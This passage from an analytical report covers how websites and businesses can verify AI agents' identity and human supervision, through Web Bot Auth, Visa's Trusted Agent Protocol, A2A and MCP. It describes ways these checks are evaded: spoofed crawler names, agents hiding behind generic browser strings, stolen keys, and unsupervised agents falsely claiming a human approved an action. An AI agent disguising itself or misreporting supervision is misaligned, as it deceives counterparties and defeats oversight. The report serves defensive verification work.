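The argument against a bare "human in the loop" label is that it covers too many arrangements to predict much about how an agent will act. Even specialists use "supervision" broadly. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) describes a framework for agents at ExxonMobil. At its middle level, "eyes on", agents act under human supervision but can take an action without approval if the company can reverse it or limit the damage. That may be a sensible rule for the company, but an action that one side can easily reverse may still harm the other. If a customer cancels a booking made by an agent, for example, a guesthouse may be left with an empty room in August.

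The label may also do harm by leading owners to check less, as labels describing a human as in charge did with readers of news comments. Owners would then be relying on a reviewer who may have spent only a few seconds on the request.

Anthropic's difficulty in counting human involvement suggests that the problem goes beyond careless wording. Its classifier had access to the instructions and conversation behind each action, far more than a guesthouse owner sees, and still labelled some unattended actions as supervised. One reason is that a conversation can contain a person's words when nobody is directing the agent, for example when it is analysing a customer's message.

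Defenders of disclosure can reply that this is an argument for a more precise statement, such as "the traveller approved this price at 2:02 p.m. after seeing the cancellation terms." Unlike "a human is supervising," that statement is clearly either true or false. An owner who receives it knows that the traveller will have trouble later denying that they agreed to $95 or had a chance to see the terms. Matplotlib's rule is also better than a bare label, because a maintainer can ask the human contributor to explain the code. The contributor could get the answers from an AI, but would at least have to be there to give them.

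The precise statement has weaknesses too. It can record what was on the traveller's screen, but not whether the traveller read it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work by Wang showing that an agent can carry out a different action from the one its user approved. An honest statement that nobody is watching could also encourage the other party to add the surprise cleaning fee. These are good reasons to limit what the statement promises and when the agent must give it, but the statement is still more informative than the bare label.

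### What a useful statement would contain

The following minimum is the author's own synthesis and not part of any existing standard. A statement about supervision should give:

- who approved the action or is monitoring it, and whether that is the principal, someone working for the deployer or another agent;
- exactly what they approved, such as this message, this price or a general plan;
- when they approved it and when the approval expires;
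- what they had in front of them, such as the full terms, the agent's summary or only a button to continue;
- how to reach someone who can stop the agent or correct its actions.

A pseudonym would be enough for the first item if someone could trace it after a dispute. For the guesthouse, the statement might read: "The traveller approved one non-refundable night on 14 August for $95 at 2:02 p.m. today, after seeing your terms in full. Reply to this address to reach them." During the haggling, the agent could give only the contact address, then the rest when it commits to a booking. That would reduce the risk of exploitation without leaving the owner uncertain about the final deal.

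When nobody has approved anything, the statement should say so: "No person has read this message. The company that runs this agent answers complaints at this address." If MJ Rathbun's post had carried such a notice with a working address, Shambaugh would have had most of the information he spent days trying to find. But the notice would still be an asserted signal, and a malicious operator could lie about all of it.

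### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A useful study would test whether supervision is a definite fact. Researchers would give two auditors the complete logs of several hundred agent sessions, including what each user saw and clicked. For each purchase or message, the auditors would independently judge whether a human was supervising at that moment and whether a person had approved that exact action. If they often disagreed about supervision but nearly always agreed about approval, deployers should stop saying that a human is supervising and report approvals instead. If they agreed about both, the claim of supervision would describe something real but would still need a public definition.

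A second study would test whether the fact is worth knowing. Companies that deploy agents would let researchers plant mistakes, such as a wrong date or a duplicate booking, and count how many the human reviewers caught before they reached the other party. The researchers would vary the kind of supervision, the number of agents per reviewer and the information on the reviewer's screen. Suppose reviewers at one company saw the full terms, had a minute per request and caught 60% of the mistakes, while reviewers at another saw a one-line summary, had fifteen seconds and caught 10%. An owner would then learn much more from asking what the reviewers saw and how long they had than from knowing that both companies used human supervision.

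## What current protocols verify about an agent

A notice that the traveller approved one night for $95 helps the guesthouse owner only if the owner has reason to believe it. Engineers have built ways to check some facts about an agent. Most of their work has gone into verifying who sent a request, because a website needs to know that before it can use any other information about the sender.

### User-agent strings and address lists

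Websites have long recognised bots by the user-agent string, which names the bot, and by the network address the request comes from, which the site can compare with a list published by the bot's operator. If a request to an airline's website names a travel company's agent and comes from an address on that company's list, the airline will usually accept it as genuine.

Anyone can copy a user-agent string, so on its own it is weak evidence of an agent's identity. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an operator may need to use a browser's string so that pages display properly, but still want sites to recognise its agent.

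Address lists are harder to fool but confusing in practice. Many agents run on rented computers. The cloud platform publishes the address as its own, the agent's company publishes it again, and little connects the address to that company. A company can buy its own block of addresses, but blocks are expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. Lists don't help with agents like Perplexity's Comet, whose requests come from the customer's own computer.

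An agent could instead share a password with each site it visits. That works between a few business partners, but not for an agent that might visit any site on the web.

### How Web Bot Auth checks a request

Web Bot Auth uses digital signatures instead. Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025, and an IETF working group has since taken it up. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote the group's draft of 1 September 2026. The group intends the draft to become an internet standard, but it expires in March 2027 unless someone updates it.

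For the traveller's agent, the check would work as follows:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a file at a known address on its website.
2. When the agent asks the airline for a page, its software signs parts of the request with the private key. These must include the airline's domain name or the full web address, and the address of the company's key file. The signature also carries the time it was made and the time it expires.
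3. The agent sends the request with three extra lines, which contain the signature, a description of what it covers, and the address of the key file.
4. The airline's server fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. The server checks that the signature fits the request and has not expired.

The airline and the agent's company don't need to have been in contact before. The airline can run the check itself or leave it to a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic. If the key file is unavailable, the server can't tell whether the signature is valid. Meunier and Major advise sites to record this separately from a pass or a failure, because the company's website may just be down.

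The signature may protect less of the request than a seller would expect. It must cover the airline's name, but it doesn't have to cover the page requested or the contents of a form. A signed request to book the $240 ticket might therefore leave the price and the passenger's name unsigned. The agent can cover them by adding and signing a hash of the form's contents, but Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. A minimal signature is also valid for any other request to the same airline until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours.

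### What a valid signature proves

A successful check proves that someone with a key published at a particular web address signed those parts of the request. If the key file is in the standard location on a company's site, the company that controls the domain vouches for the key. The airline can then recognise the same sender next week, even if the company has changed its keys.

Meunier and Major caution that a valid signature does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The domain name may lead the airline to a well-known company or to a newly created site. The protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise them, and it does not stop an operator whose agent gets a bad reputation from switching to a new address.

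The signature carries no information about autonomy or supervision either. How a user directs the agent is outside the draft's scope, and the "user" in its definitions may be another system. When someone using ChatGPT's agent takes over to type in a card number, their requests presumably carry the same signature as the agent's, because the same remote browser sends them.

An agent's credentials don't prove that an AI model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use them, much as a bot can log in to a person's account. An airline selling a ticket may not care whether a language model or a simple script filled in the form, but a service that offers special access to AI agents would. The paper argues for a separate test of whether a model is taking part.

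An agent's software can also add other signed claims to the request, but if one says that the traveller approved the fare, the recipient still has only the deployer's word for it.

Two companies can also sign the same request. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent uses a remote browser that another company runs. The agent signs its part, and the browser then signs the request, including the agent's signature. The signatures show the website that the browser passed on a request signed by Alice's agent, but not that the agent allowed the browser to act on the agent's behalf.

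A website can't infer anything from a missing signature, because nearly everyone who browses the web sends unsigned requests. Meunier and Major write that their draft gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. A website may still refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, which an ordinary browser could not supply.

### The purpose and trigger fields

A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), comes closer to describing how an agent works. It proposes a "Signature Agent Card", a file that an operator publishes about its agent. The card can give a name, a contact address, how many requests to expect and whether the agent follows a site's published rules for bots. It can also state the agent's purpose, such as "search", and its "trigger", which is either "fetcher" for an agent that makes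 requests a user initiated or "crawler" for one that scans on its own.

Both fields are still in the latest version of the draft, dated 27 October 2026. They were top-level entries on the card in May, but in June Guerreiro and colleagues moved them into a section for information about bots, where they remain. Earlier versions advised operators to choose the purpose from a standard vocabulary, but the October version only mentions one as a possibility. The main Web Bot Auth draft no longer shows a purpose field in its example.

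The October version also added a warning that everything in the section about bots, including purpose and trigger, is the operator's own claim, and that sites must not treat it as verified behaviour. A valid card proves only that whoever controls the web address published it.

Even an honest operator would struggle to fill in the trigger for some agents. Suppose a user says in May "book me a week in Lisbon when the fares look good", and the agent checks 30 airline sites every hour until August. The user started the task, but no person prompts each request. "Fetcher" would wrongly suggest that someone is waiting for the page, while "crawler" would wrongly suggest that the agent isn't shopping for a specific person. The card also describes the agent in general, so it can't show when a user starts watching.

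The working group has not adopted this companion draft, whose authors work for Cloudflare and Amazon. Several parts are unfinished, including most of the privacy section.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched on 14 October 2025, applies Web Bot Auth to shopping. Cloudflare (2025), which helped develop the protocol, announced that it was also working with Mastercard and American Express. The protocol's main addition to Web Bot Auth is a company that vouches for the agent. A developer registers its agent with Visa, which adds the agent's public key to a directory it runs. An airline that finds the key there learns that the agent is what Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* calls "Visa-approved".

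Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how Cloudflare checks such a request for a seller. Most of the steps are those of Web Bot Auth, with two additions:

- The agent must include a nonce, a string that it uses only once. Cloudflare keeps a record of recent nonces and rejects a request that repeats one.
- The agent must label the request with a tag for browsing or a tag for paying, so the seller can admit agents that want to look at fares and apply stricter rules to those that want to buy.

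The signature also covers more than Web Bot Auth requires. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), it applies to one site and one page. In Lohe and Allen's example, it is valid for an hour. The user-agent string in the same example names both Chrome and the shopping agent, so an operator may not have to hide what its software is to get pages to display properly.

Visa presents the signature as proof that an agent is legitimate and has the user's permission to act. The evidence of legitimacy is Visa's approval, which is useful if Visa screens developers well. The evidence of permission is weaker, because none of the checks Lohe and Allen list uses a key that belongs to the traveller. The agent signs the request with its own key, so the seller relies on the developer, and on Visa's judgement of the developer, for the claim that the traveller wanted to buy. The protocol has further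 signatures for identifying the customer and for payment, and a bank can still refuse an invalid payment token.

The paying tag also doesn't indicate whether a person is supervising the agent. An agent would use the same tag for a ticket the traveller had approved a second earlier and for one it chose alone while the traveller was asleep. *From bot to buyer* (Forestell, 2025), by Visa's product chief, lists three things sellers can learn through the protocol: whether the agent may engage with them, who the consumer is, and whether the agent can complete the transaction. None of the three is about how freely the agent acts.

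A seller may learn more about the traveller than about the agent. With the traveller's consent, the agent can pass on an email address, a phone number, a loyalty number and a reference to a card the seller already has on file. These details help the airline recognise a returning customer and fill in the booking form, and would also help it contact the traveller about a mistake.

### The Agent2Agent protocol

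Agent2Agent, or A2A, is for agents that deal with other agents, rather than with websites as in the protocols so far. For example, a traveller's assistant could use it to ask an airline's sales agent for a fare. Google created it, the Linux Foundation has hosted it since June 2025, and it reached version 1.0 in 2026, according to Tyk's *A2A protocol*.

An agent that offers a service through A2A publishes an "agent card" that lists what it can do and how to contact it. The publisher can sign the card, using software that first puts the contents into a standard form, with the entries in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that the same card always produces the same signature. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the signature identifies a key and gives the address of the key set, where the reader's software fetches the key.

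Signing a card is optional, but agents that read a signed card should check the signature. Someone who sets up a fake airline can still sign its card with a valid signature. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* stresses that a valid signature isn't enough, because the reader also has to decide which signers to accept and what to do if one withdraws a key or a card.

The card also describes only the agent that provides the service. The traveller's assistant can read the airline's card before asking for a fare, but it does not need a card of its own. The airline's agent learns about the assistant mainly from the credentials the assistant presents. Google's early specification requires the agent that provides the service to authenticate every request, so the airline can find out whose credentials they are and perhaps what they allow.

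The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* keeps the assistant's decision-making private by design. Under its principle of "opaque execution", agents that work together do not have to share their internal thoughts, plans or tools. A company has good reasons to want this, since its agent's plans may reveal its prices or its customer's budget. The same principle also prevents the airline from seeing whether a person is involved.

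An A2A task pauses in the "input-required" state when the agent doing the work needs more information, and in the "auth-required" state when it needs further credentials. The airline's agent could pause a booking to ask whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable. It would receive the same "yes" whether the assistant asked the traveller or answered by itself. The pause gives a person the chance to decide, but the reply doesn't show whether anyone did. Credentials are better evidence of a person's involvement if only the traveller can supply them, for example by logging in with a fingerprint.

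Developers could add what is missing through extensions. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference for version 1, describes extensions that an agent can list on its card and require the other side to support. An airline's agent could use one to require callers to state who approved a booking and when. Every caller would then give this information in the same format, but the airline would still need a way to check it.

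### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects AI applications to outside tools and data. An airline could use it to offer one tool that searches for fares and another that books them. A traveller's assistant could then call these tools without visiting the airline's web pages.

MCP's specification gives the clearest advice on human supervision of any protocol here. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show the user which tools the model can use and ask for confirmation before operations. But this advice is for the maker of the traveller's application. The airline's server receives the same call to the booking tool whether the traveller pressed "allow", chose "always allow" a month ago or was never asked.

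MCP lets the airline's server warn the application about a risky tool by marking it "destructive", meaning that the tool may make changes that are hard to undo. A careful application might then ask its user before using the tool, but the server isn't told whether the user was asked.

An airline's MCP server can also ask the user a question through the application, a feature called elicitation. The application replies that the user accepted, declined or dismissed the request. Elicitation is the closest MCP comes to a signal of supervision, but the reply is only the application's assertion, since a modified application could accept every request automatically. The November 2025 version of MCP added a stronger form, in which the server sends the user to a web page. The airline could require a login there and check the result directly instead of relying on the application's reply.

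A server can require the user to sign in before it offers any tools. The application then holds an access token that shows which account it is using and what it may do. For the airline, this is decent evidence that the traveller once connected the assistant to the account, but not that the traveller knows about today's booking.

### How many agents identify themselves

The best survey of how agents behave, Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index, is a year old. Of the 30 products it covers, only seven published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a site could check, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

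These figures describe the end of 2025, a few months after Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth and Visa launched its protocol. More agents probably sign their requests now. Cloudflare runs one programme for verified bots and another for agents that sign, according to *Proof-of-Agentness*, and the card networks' plans give shopping agents a commercial reason to join. But neither the index, which counted what developers documented, nor a list of programmes shows what share of agents' requests are signed. Cloudflare could measure that share for the sites it serves, which would be a better guide to adoption than announcements are.

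The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on the subject in early 2026. That February, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and requested comments on how organisations should identify agents, limit their authority and log their actions. It also asked how to tie an agent's identity to a person's so that the person can authorise what the agent does. The same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on agent standards that includes research on agent security and identity.

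The concept paper's examples are agents used inside organisations to help staff, handle security or write software. A company can inspect its own agents and discipline the people who run them, but a guesthouse owner who gets an email from a stranger's agent can do neither. NIST's answers may therefore not apply to the owner's situation.

### Who decides which agents get in

Critics of these schemes worry that a few large companies will decide which agents may use the web. Employees of Cloudflare, Google and Amazon wrote the two Web Bot Auth drafts. Visa and Mastercard run the directories for their own shopping agents. Cloudflare checks signatures for sellers. Lohe and Allen described plans for a setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other defences against bots. An honest agent that someone runs at home would still have to get through those defences.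 A company that competes with one of these large companies might have even more trouble.

The signature itself in Web Bot Auth requires no registration or third party. Anyone with a web domain can publish a key, and any site can check it without Cloudflare's help. A list of agents can be as simple as a public file on the code-sharing site GitHub. Small operators may even benefit, because a signature costs much less than a private block of network addresses. Forestell defends Visa's role differently, arguing that sellers at its more than 175 million merchant locations can't build a separate connection for each AI platform.

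This reply doesn't settle who chooses the agents on the list. When the airline receives a valid signature from an unknown domain, it learns only that it doesn't know the domain. The airline could investigate, but will more likely use a list that Cloudflare or Visa maintains, and the owner of a guesthouse with a ready-made website may never see the setting. Unlisted agents could therefore be shut out of the web even if the protocol is open. Visa told VentureBeat, in *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, that its specifications apply to its own network at first and that it is working with standards bodies to make them compatible with others. Shared lists would spare developers from registering with each network, but would also make a refusal harder to get around.

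People who run their own agents need a domain to publish a key, and Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person can be used to track that person. The draft recommends keys that represent a company or a role, which is little help to a traveller running an agent on a laptop.

### What each protocol covers

The table shows what a counterparty can learn about an agent from each protocol's own signals. "Verifiable" assumes that the counterparty trusts whoever issued the key or credential. Web Bot Auth is "asserted" in the first column because the site relies on the operator's claim that a key signs only for software, although few people have a reason to pose as a bot. The last row covers the Agent Payments Protocol, whose signed mandates record what the user approved.

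| Protocol | That it is a machine | Who answers for it | What the principal authorised | Autonomy level | Supervision status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Asserted | Asserted | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Web Bot Auth | Asserted | Verifiable, as far as a domain name | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Signature Agent Card | Asserted | Asserted | Absent | Asserted, as "fetcher" or "crawler" | Absent |
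| Trusted Agent Protocol | Verifiable, through Visa's approval | Verifiable, through Visa's directory | Asserted | Absent | Absent |
| A2A, agent with a signed card | Asserted | Verifiable | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| A2A, agent that calls it | Asserted | Verifiable, from its credentials | Verifiable, if the credentials state it | Absent | Absent |
| MCP, application that calls a tool | Asserted | Verifiable, if the server requires sign-in | Verifiable, as far as the account's permissions | Absent | Asserted, if the server asks the user a question |
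| Agent Payments Protocol | Verifiable, if the agent signs the purchase | Verifiable, through the user's credential or the agent's provider | Verifiable | Absent | Verifiable, only for approval of the exact purchase and only if the user's own key signs |

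## How the signals can be faked

Suppose the guesthouse owner takes an extra $10 off for any agent whose traveller is watching, because a watched agent seems less likely to get the dates wrong. Current protocols give the owner no way to check whether the traveller is watching, so an agent working alone can get the same $10 just by saying that its traveller is.

How far the owner can trust a claim of supervision depends on how many unsupervised agents make it. Suppose 80 of 100 agents are supervised and always say so. If half of the other 20 falsely say the same, 90 agents make the claim and it is true of 80, so hearing it raises the owner's confidence that an agent is supervised from 80% to about 89%. If all 20 make the claim, the owner's confidence stays at 80%. If checks cut the share of unsupervised agents that lie to 5%, only one of the 20 makes the claim, and hearing it raises the owner's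 confidence to 80/81, or about 99%.

If *s* is the share of agents that are supervised and *f* is the share of unsupervised agents that falsely claim to be supervised, the probability that a claim is true is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*). This probability is lower when supervision is rare, which is much worse for the owner.

| Unsupervised agents that claim supervision | Confidence if 80% of agents are supervised | Confidence if 20% are supervised |
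|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 83% |
| 50% | 89% | 33% |
| 100% | 80% | 20% |

The right-hand column may become the more realistic one, since people tend to give agents more freedom as they get used to them.

### When a claim deserves belief

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a signal can be informative even when people have a reason to lie. Employers can't see in advance how productive an applicant will be. A degree can help them judge this even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that productive people find the degree easier to earn. The signal has to be harder to send for those who would be lying. A $1 fee for every claim of supervision wouldn't help the owner, because a liar would pay it to get a $10 discount. Asking the traveller to confirm with a tap on their phone would work better, because this takes a second if the traveller is watching, and an agent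 can't easily do it for them if they are asleep.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what economists call cheap talk, messages that take no money or effort to send. Such messages can still be informative if both sides want similar things. As their interests diverge, the messages become vaguer, and beyond a certain point the listener does best to ignore them. The agent and the owner both want the right dates on the booking, so the owner can usually believe what the agent says about dates. They want different prices, so the owner has less reason to trust a claim that earns the agent a discount. The owner can also believe an agent that admits nobody is watching it, because the agent may lose the discount by saying so.

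### Machines posing as people

Some AI systems visit websites under the name of an ordinary browser. Amazon complained that Comet did this. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to expose such visitors. The researchers set up 20 websites that showed each visiting program different details. One program might read that Alice comes from New York, and another that she comes from Los Angeles. The researchers then asked chatbots about these details. If a chatbot's answers repeatedly matched what one visitor had seen, that visitor was probably its source.

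Of the 18 chatbots that gave usable answers, six relied at least partly on website visits made under generic browser names. Moonshot AI's Kimi appeared to rotate through many such names, possibly to avoid detection.

This method works only afterwards, and only on systems that repeat what they read. A shop needs to identify a visitor during the visit and can learn nothing from a missing signature, so its remaining option is to study the visitor's behaviour. *Proof-of-Agentness* tested this on 720 visits, in which twelve people, six kinds of ordinary bot and three kinds of AI agent carried out three shopping tasks. Four classifiers, using 40 features that a website can observe, averaged 95.8% accuracy.

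An error rate of 4.2% could still lead a shop to flag more people than agents. If 20 of its next 1,000 visitors were agents, and it misjudged 4.2% of each group, it would flag about 19 agents and 41 people. It could reasonably ask those 60 visitors for another check, but it would be wrong to block them. Twelve people are also too few to represent everyone who shops online, including those who use screen readers or other software that makes their clicks look unusual.

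### Agents posing as another company's agent

Many websites let well-known AI crawlers and agents in, so attackers can get in by using their names. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers posing as AI agents visited one marketplace 414,210 times to try stolen passwords. Cequence Security's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one attacker who used the names of 32 AI bots. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports more than six million fake AI crawler requests that searched for private files.

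In August 2026 the security company GreyNoise found scanners using the names of crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The name used to imitate Anthropic's ClaudeBot was identical to the real one, so no rule based on the name could distinguish them. The scanners could be recognised by their behaviour, because they never requested robots.txt, the file that tells bots which pages they may read. Genuine crawlers normally fetch it first.

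A site can avoid relying on such clues by comparing the visitor's network address with the company's published list or checking a signature. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, notes that impostors can't fake the signed requests of ChatGPT's agent the way they fake crawler names. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) considers two ways an impostor might try to use a trading agent's reputation. If the impostor presents the other agent's identifier, it can't produce a matching signature. If it presents its own identifier but claims to be the other agent, a registry lookup returns its real name. These defences work only if the counterparty checks the signature and the registry.

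Most websites don't check whether an agent's name is genuine. In *The AI Traffic Report*, DataDome, another seller of bot protection, says it sent requests under false agent names to about 700,000 of the most visited websites and that most let them in. In a separate test, DataDome sent ten automated visitors to each of 21,491 sites, and 65.3% admitted all ten, according to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026).

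### How much of the traffic is fake

Security companies usually publicise the number of fake requests, which is large because the web is large, but fakes are a small share of AI agent traffic in DataDome's data. Its network handled 7.9 billion AI agent requests in January and February 2026. DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that misused the name of Meta's crawler and 7.9 million that misused ChatGPT-User, a name OpenAI uses for visits on behalf of its users. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation in February, but nearly 98% of the requests under its name were genuine.

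An academic study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), found similarly low rates. Among visits to one institution's websites, 33 of the 9,103 labelled as Googlebot (0.4%) and 381 of the 15,132 labelled as Baidu's crawler (2.5%) were suspected fakes. The institution's filters may have removed other impostors before the count.

At the other extreme, Forrester (2026), in *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake*, studied the visitors to a new website. The fake share was even higher for traffic labelled as Googlebot. A new site probably gets few genuine visits from AI assistants, so even a modest number of automated scans can make up most of its traffic. The guesthouse's website may be more like Forrester's than like a large retailer's.

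The figures are also hard to compare. DataDome gives the percentage of requests that are fake, while HUMAN Security gives a "spoof ratio", the number of verified requests for each fake one, so a higher ratio means a smaller share of fakes. Checks based on network addresses make mistakes, too. A genuine agent running from an address its company forgot to list counts as fake, and an impostor on the same cloud service as the real agent may count as genuine if the check identifies only the network.

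### Real credentials in the wrong hands

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz gained access to credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on the site, according to Fortune (2026). They included API keys, secret strings that a program sends to identify its account. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) explains that anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's credentials, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand.

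Wiz showed that impersonation was possible but didn't count how often it happened. Moltbook held secrets that let anyone who obtained them act as an agent. Signatures would have limited the exposure, because a site that checks them needs only public keys, which a thief can't use to impersonate an agent.

A thief could still take the private key from the agent's computer. A company that discovers the theft can delete the matching public key from its website, but Meunier and Major acknowledge that their Web Bot Auth draft includes no means of revocation, so the company can't alert the sites that rely on the key. Each site stops accepting the stolen key only when it next refreshes its saved copy of the company's keys, and the sample key file in the draft allows sites to keep that copy for 24 hours. Setting signatures to expire within minutes doesn't stop the thief, who can use the key to make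 new ones. Expiry does limit the reuse of a signature copied without the key, and single-use strings such as those in Visa's protocol prevent such reuse almost entirely.

Lending is harder to detect because if a traveller lets a friend's agent use a valid credential, the key and every signature are genuine. The airline can reduce the damage by accepting credentials only for small or specific purchases. Hardware that never releases the key also helps, since the friend would need to borrow the device.

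### People posing as agents

*MIT Technology Review* found that people posing as agents had written some of the most widely shared posts on Moltbook, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Moltbook’s Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics*. The site had drawn worldwide attention for posts in which agents appeared to found a religion and write manifestos against humanity. Its count of 1.5 million agents was also misleading, because about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each, as Roytburg (2026) reported from Wiz's analysis.

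Li tried to separate people from agents by the timing of their posts. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person who steps in makes the gaps between posts uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours give about 0.09, while three gaps of half an hour followed by one of 14.5 hours have the same average but give about 1.5.

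Li classed 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous because they scored below 0.5, and 54.8% as human-influenced because they scored above 1.0. The rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

However, timing is weak evidence about any one account. A faulty computer can make an agent's posts irregular, and a person can write posts in advance for software to publish on a regular schedule. Li also looked for promotional language and suspicious owner profiles, but neither matched the timing results. The irregular accounts returned first after the shutdown, which Li takes as confirmation. But someone had to reconnect every agent by hand, so accounts with attentive owners would have returned first anyway.

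An agent whose activity is perfectly regular may still be carrying out a person's plan. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that operators use configuration files to set the beliefs, personalities and posting rules of Moltbook agents. The study also found that people bypassed the site's verification of agents to run spam campaigns.

A site could instead test for a language model directly. *Proof-of-Agentness* proposes a challenge in which the visitor reads a long passage and answers a question about it. Eight models averaged 96.5% on 100 challenges, using 1,647 tokens of text each time. The challenge should stop simple scripts, but a person could pass it by reading the passage or pasting it into a chatbot, so it wouldn't have kept human authors off Moltbook.

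The shopping app Nate is a more serious case, if the allegations are true. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, charged the company's founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Nate offered to complete purchases on any shopping site with one tap, and Saniger allegedly told investors that its AI could do so "without human intervention". The company raised more than $40 million. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand.

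The alleged victims were investors, but the same deception could matter to customers, who might give software a home address that they wouldn't give a stranger in a call centre. No test on the shops' websites would have exposed it, because the shops saw people placing orders, as they normally do. The evidence was inside the company, on a dashboard showing Nate's automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard and called the rate a trade secret. An auditor with access could have compared its figures with what investors were told.

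### Unsupervised agents that claim supervision

A deployer could also falsely claim that a human supervises its agent. There seems to be no well-documented public case of an agent making this false claim to a counterparty. The lack of cases is weak evidence of honesty, because few agents say anything about supervision and the people they tell can't check it. Impersonated crawlers are easier to count because their network addresses give some independent evidence of who sent them.

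Companies may exaggerate their human supervision more often than they lie about it outright. A travel company may sincerely believe that a human supervises its agents even if its reviewer rushes through 240 requests an hour, which would make fraud hard to prove.

The best check on a specific claim, such as that the traveller approved $95 at 2:02 p.m., is a signature made with the traveller's own key. Checking a general claim that someone is watching the agent requires an audit of what the supervisor saw and did.

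### When the signer lies

The deployer could sign a statement that the traveller approved $95 when the traveller was asleep. The owner's software would still accept the signature, which proves only that the deployer made the statement. A longer key or a better algorithm would not fix this. Signing in secure hardware could show which software produced the statement, but that software might still record an approval whenever a timer runs out.

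A deployer can't easily deny a statement it has signed, so an auditor can take a random sample of signed claims and ask for the records behind them, including who approved each booking and what was on the screen. A dishonest deployer could write those records afterwards. Requiring the deployer to send the owner a hash of each record with the claim would reveal any later change. The deployer could still invent a record before sending the claim, so the auditor should also contact some of the travellers.

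Audits deter lying only if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. If each false claim earns a deployer a $10 discount and audits expose one in 50, lying is profitable unless the penalty for each exposed claim exceeds $500. Refunding the discount would be far too little. Contracts with booking sites could set a larger penalty, and general laws against fraud may apply. The Nate indictment shows that prosecutors will bring charges over alleged lies about human involvement, at least when investors have put in millions, but few would pursue a case over a $10 discount. There is also no one to hold liable when an agent's operator is anonymous, as with MJ Rathbun.

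Losing access can be a stronger threat to a company than a fine. A directory that lists trusted agents could remove a deployer whose claims repeatedly prove false, and sites that use the directory would then stop trusting that deployer's signatures. Removal does nothing for the site owners whom the deployer has already deceived, and it depends on sites refreshing their lists promptly.

Reputation works better for deployers than for individual travellers. A traveller may never book the same guesthouse again, but a company whose agents contact thousands of guesthouses has a reputation to protect, provided that owners can pool their complaints. Since the company could start again under a new web address, a directory could ask new signers for a deposit and return it after a year of clean audits. This would meet Spence's condition, because honest signers would get their money back and liars would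 probably lose it. The deposit would also be another obstacle for people who run agents at home.

### Measuring false claims of supervision

Owners most need to know, for each deployer, what share of supervision claims are false. This differs from the share of unsupervised agents that lie. In the example with checks, 5% of unsupervised agents lied, but only one in 81 supervision claims was false.

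To measure how often a deployer's claims of supervision are false, an independent auditor would draw claims at random, compare each with the session's records and ask the traveller about it within a day or so, while memories are fresh. The auditor would need a published definition of supervision, because careless companies could otherwise pass the audit by using a loose one. If none of 300 random claims were false, the true share of false claims would very likely be below 1%, and an owner could reasonably rely on that deployer's word for a $95 room. If the false share was close to the share of all agents that are unsupervised, the claim would be worthless as evidence of supervision.

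Auditors could also open accounts with each deployer, start agents, leave them unattended and record how often the agents claimed to be supervised. This would measure *f* without relying on the deployer's records.

Both measurements would have to continue after supervision starts to earn a discount. Deployers have little to gain from lying about supervision today, so a low rate of false claims now wouldn't show that the claim can be trusted once it is worth $10. A booking site could test this by offering the discount in some regions first and comparing the rates of false claims. If false claims rose sharply where the discount applied, owners should stop rewarding the claim alone and ask for proof that a person had approved the booking.

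## Ways to prove that a person approved an action

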